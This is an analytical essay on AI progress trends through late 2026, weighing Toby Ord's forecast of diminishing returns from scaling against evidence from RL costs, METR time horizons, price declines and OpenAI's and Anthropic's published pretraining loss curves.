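The argument also doesn't explain the shallow slope by itself. If a model always needed 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount through RL, the line on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but stay as steep. It would flatten only if the model learned less from each unit of compute as training went on. That could happen as companies move to longer tasks, where each reward comes after more tokens.

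### Tasks that are hard to check

Ord's best guess is that RL's inefficiency shows up as a lack of breadth. Pretraining on the internet improves a model at thousands of things its developers never had in mind, while RL mostly improves the skills they chose to train. DeepMind's earlier game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. High scores on the benchmarks that companies target may therefore be a weaker guide to a model's other abilities than they used to be.

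Companies can most easily train skills whose results a computer can check. In an essay on AI governance, Ord also expects longer reasoning to help most where solutions are objectively verifiable, as in some mathematics and programming. A computer can score every task in the original set used for METR's time horizons, so the measured progress comes from the kind of work where RL does best.

Limited evidence suggests that gains are weaker elsewhere. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index. Ord's view predicts this, but real work also differs from benchmarks in other ways, and a single test can't show how fast models are improving at such work.

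Progress on such tasks is also hard to see. Sean Goedecke, who blogs about AI, argues that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looked huge because GPT-3 was plainly less capable than nearly all people. Now that models are often about as good as the person judging them, that person can't easily tell how quickly they are improving. Epoch AI reports that companies have been extending RL beyond mathematics and coding, so the range of tasks it improves may be growing.

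### Are agents getting more expensive?

If longer time horizons depend on ever more inference, the best agents could become too expensive to use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, from December 2025, Ord looks for signs of this in a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task. He divides the spending by the time horizon, measured in the hours a person would need for the task, to get an hourly cost.

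At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs were far higher on the longest tasks a model could do. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord warns that if this continued, practical use would lag further behind the headline trend in time horizons.

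Ord calls the evidence moderate and lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, METR estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from o1's prices, and he did not fit a trend numerically or plot hourly cost against release date.

In a reply from the AI safety group Redwood Research, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) gives two reasons why an AI agent's costs may rise. The agent may be doing a longer task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to being uneconomical. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came with the first kind of increase, but illustrated the point with invented data.

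Redwood Research then analysed METR's records, comparing the cost of tokens with the cost of human labour on tasks that each model completed near its own 50% time horizon. Recent leading models cost about 3% as much as people, and that percentage showed no upward trend. When Redwood excluded successes that cost more than 1/32 as much as human labour, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

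The analysis also identifies a problem with Ord's method. The spending on METR's chart is a cap on each task, and some of the successes that raise a model's 50% horizon are on tasks much longer than the horizon itself. In effect, Ord divided the budget for a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. GPT-5's median cost for the one-to-two-hour tasks it completed was $1.29, but it needed a cap of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

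Redwood Research has the better evidence on whether hourly costs are rising, since it used costs for individual tasks and more recent models. The 3% figure is less certain because it leaves out failed attempts, and models probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks. Including failures raised the cost of o1 and o3 but still produced no upward trend. The figures are also in dollars, so falling computing prices could hide some growth in the number of operations.

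### Rising bills and falling prices

The price of any fixed level of performance is falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with o3 in January 2025 and about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

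The rate of decline varies widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold a year on AIME problems and 24-fold on an easier set of mathematics questions. Epoch AI attributes the fall to better hardware, more concise reasoning and smaller models that learn to imitate larger ones. It warns that these smaller models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

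Frontier costs can rise at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this year's best model can do a one-hour task for $10, and next year's can do an eight-hour task for $100. The cost of a frontier task would rise tenfold, while the cost of the one-hour task, at Roodman's rate, would fall to about 77 cents. Per hour of human work, the frontier price would rise only from $10 to $12.50.

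Ord's argument about returns concerns how much extra compute a new ability takes at the frontier. A 13-fold yearly fall in price doesn't settle that, because the fall comes largely from better methods and hardware, and the next ability could still need exponentially more compute. The fall does shorten the time a new ability stays too expensive to use. If the ability starts at M times an affordable price and the price falls by a factor of f each year, the wait is log M / log f years. Ord assumed a fourfold yearly fall for o3-preview, so its thousandfold gap would take five years to close. At 13-fold, it would take 2.7 years, or 3.6 if the gap was 10,000-fold.

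Longer reasoning might also improve the models themselves. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In training, it searched through possible moves, learned to predict the results of its search without searching, and then searched again from this better starting point. By the end it played at about the level of a human professional with no search at all. If developers could do the same with language models, they would need the long reasoning only once, in training, and every later user would benefit. Ord thought this could speed up progress considerably, but was not at all sure it would work.

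## Has AI progress slowed as Ord expected?

The main measures of AI ability showed no slowdown by December 2026, though Ord had expected only a slight one by then. More surprisingly, progress in pretraining, which he thought was slowing, seems to have sped up.

### The forecast

In a February 2026 thread with Tremlett, Ord predicted that scaling, which he called a "tail-wind" behind AI progress since 2020, would become half as strong. By scaling he meant adding more chips to get more useful abilities. He expected it to remain important, but no longer to be the main factor in how fast AI improves or which company is ahead. He was neutral on whether the pretraining scaling laws would keep holding, and thought progress from scaling could fade even if they did.

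Another participant, Ben West, asked whether the tail-wind would halve again with every generation of models. Ord replied that he didn't mean a regular decline like that, and that he was not predicting AI would improve at half its earlier speed. He later said he expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, though not necessarily much, and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought that until then companies could still increase RL compute tenfold twice, and that a lot of new compute was about to arrive.

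In a rough calculation of what a halved tail-wind might mean (not Ord's own), compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, which is half the growth on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, and anything that improves with the logarithm of effective compute improves about 28% more slowly. That slowdown would be easy to miss in a single year of noisy benchmark scores.

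Only the slight slowdown Ord expected in 2026 can be judged so far, and even that is difficult. He said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising because companies were spending more on inference, and a benchmark that ignores cost would not show that spending. The halving concerns the causes of progress, so it could happen without any slowdown if better methods made up the difference.

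### Can new methods replace old ones?

A common reply to Ord is that each method of scaling brings large gains that then level off, but that AI companies have so far found another method in time. Someone who made his argument in 2023, when gains from pretraining were slowing, would have missed the later gains from RL and longer reasoning. On this view, the long upward trend is a series of stacked S-shaped curves.

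Another version of the reply doesn't depend on a new method. If AI companies' spending levelled off as a share of the economy, better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by about 1.4. Together, they would multiply it by about 4.2 a year, or by ten every 1.6 years.

This is a good argument against stagnation but not against a slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 4.2-fold a year is a little under 60% as fast as the twelvefold growth Ord started from. The threefold gain from algorithms may also shrink if compute grows more slowly, since some algorithms work better at larger scale.

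Ord accepts much of the reply. He compares stacked S-curves to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He says he is pointing out the limits of current methods and doesn't deny that there could be new ones. But nobody knows whether the next method will arrive in time, so he thinks we should expect less help from scaling than before.

West then asked whether a straight line of progress to the end of 2026 would be evidence of a new S-curve. Ord gave reasons why existing methods might sustain progress that long. So a straight line in 2026 is only weak evidence against him, and it also gives his forecast little support.

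### Benchmarks and time horizons

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

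The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, did not speed up. WeirdML V2 gives a model no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that companies' recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming or mathematics, where RL works best, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

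Epoch AI compared reasoning models with earlier models, so its comparison is of little use for judging progress in 2026. Its ECI scores by release date are more useful. The best score rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 150 in August and 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. METR found no break in the ECI trend later in 2026 either.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's time horizons in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes an earlier doubling time of four months and says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For example, when METR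 asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This fits Ord's view that RL mostly improves work that is easy to check, though it is again a result from a single point in time.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

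Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The distortion therefore matters most for older models and gives little reason to dismiss recent doublings at horizons of several hours.

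### OpenAI publishes its loss

Companies rarely publish their models' pretraining loss, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted AI companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of code that it had kept out of training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The last two columns below follow from the loss, taking it as nats per token.

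| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model with groundbreaking mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Across the whole range, loss falls by 0.23 nats, or 23%. Ord was right that loss improves slowly, but this case also illustrates that the size of a change in loss is a poor guide to its importance, partly because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code were, hypothetically, 0.5 nats, the same models would have removed nearly half of the reducible loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, where the typical probability would be about 50%.

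According to the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

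In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) says OpenAI's chart confirms that pretraining never plateaued. That seems right for 2026, but the chart is nearly flat before then, which supports Ord's view that pretraining had largely stalled, at least at OpenAI. Ord had also suspected in February that companies would go back to getting what they could out of pretraining, though he doesn't seem to have expected them to get so much.

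### Was it more compute?

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, but Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that plot, readers can't tell whether the acceleration came from better returns to compute or from OpenAI using more compute.

Jared Kaplan, who co-authored the original scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's figures in a reply to Pachocki. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives GPT-4.5's loss as about 0.876. That is nearly 4% below GPT-4's, for roughly ten times the pretraining compute. With Kaplan's old exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute should have lowered the loss by 11%. GPT-4.5 therefore improved less from the extra compute than even Ord's figures would suggest, although the old exponent came from different text and the two models may split text into tokens differently. Newer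 OpenAI models use a vocabulary of longer tokens, and if OpenAI did not correct for this, its chart understates their improvement.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and often far less. That is under five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, whereas each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

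This is some of the best evidence for Ord's claim that adding compute would matter less, and it weakens the case for a slowdown. Anthropic reached the frontier with training runs only modestly larger than GPT-4's, so most of the improvement must have come from other sources, such as better algorithms, data or RL. However, McCandlish's figure leaves out the large amount of compute that companies use for experiments and for running models for customers.

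### Why didn't benchmark scores speed up too?

If loss fell several times faster in 2026, we might expect benchmark scores to have risen faster too. METR found no such acceleration in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. ECI and METR's index both let models use tokens flexibly. OpenAI's earlier gains may therefore have come mostly from better use of long reasoning, and its 2026 gains more from pretraining, which would leave the overall trend straight.

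METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. If correct, it would be a clear case of one method replacing another. One test is whether scores at a fixed, small number of output tokens rose faster in 2026 than before, as the hypothesis predicts.

Kaplan's (2026) reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes it more plausible. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what RL adds, and supports this with OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's internal capability index. The numbers below are from oaoage.

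| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss, while GPT-4.5, with a clearly lower loss, scored only 10 points more. Anthropic's own models show a smaller version of this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

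Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude model in 2023. It includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last with a much lower loss. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measured loss on different code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

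### Ord's objections to the loss data

Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* calls this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord also objected to testing on code. Companies have trained recent models more heavily on code, so these models could have become better at predicting it without improving as much on other text.

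*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), a study by Ivanov of the research group Aether, bears on the second objection. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released from January 2025 to July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material). He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from this loss and the model's release date.

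At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This was 52% as fast as the best open models improved, at 13.3 points a year (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The choice of text made little difference to this result, and the three measures of loss correlated strongly.

This makes Ord's objection less worrying but doesn't fully answer it. Code and other text gave similar results across 19 open models, but OpenAI could have changed its training data in 2026 in a way that helped on its own code. Correlations between individual datasets were also sometimes weaker than those between the mixtures, and OpenAI used a single codebase. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its loss on several kinds of text.

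The 52% figure suggests that about half of recent progress in open models came from improvements that pretraining loss doesn't capture, mostly from later training and more inference. Ivanov warns that the proportion may differ for the leading companies' closed models.

### What caused the acceleration?

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's loss curve is that delayed improvements to pretraining arrived together. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. gw suggests that once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use compute it already had. This would also explain why Anthropic's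 curve bends less. gw infers this from public remarks and timing, and offers it as the default hypothesis until someone finds a better one.

Anthropic's benchmark scores need a different explanation, because they began rising faster in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's ECI scores did not accelerate until a year later, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If the frontier had sped up both times, it would now be moving four times as fast as it originally did, and it isn't. Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale RL as OpenAI, but later.

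METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, published in early November, suggests that AI systems may be making AI progress there about twice as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as strong evidence that AI is already very useful in research. Compute growth had not accelerated, so extra research labour apparently sped up progress without a matching increase in computing power. Davidson accepts that a compute shortage could still limit the effect later, and that part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did with RL.

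*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's index and finds that the data fit a more modest interpretation, in which the index jumped once with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump as the only explanation, and dprkay agrees that some acceleration remains, probably because Anthropic uses Mythos in its own research.

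These causes could all have contributed. Catching up on pretraining or RL should give a company a limited boost, while help from AI should grow as the models improve. Nostalgebraist finds that each company's scores rose in roughly a straight line after its speed-up. This counts slightly against a growing contribution from AI, but Anthropic has released few models since late 2025 and the data are noisy.
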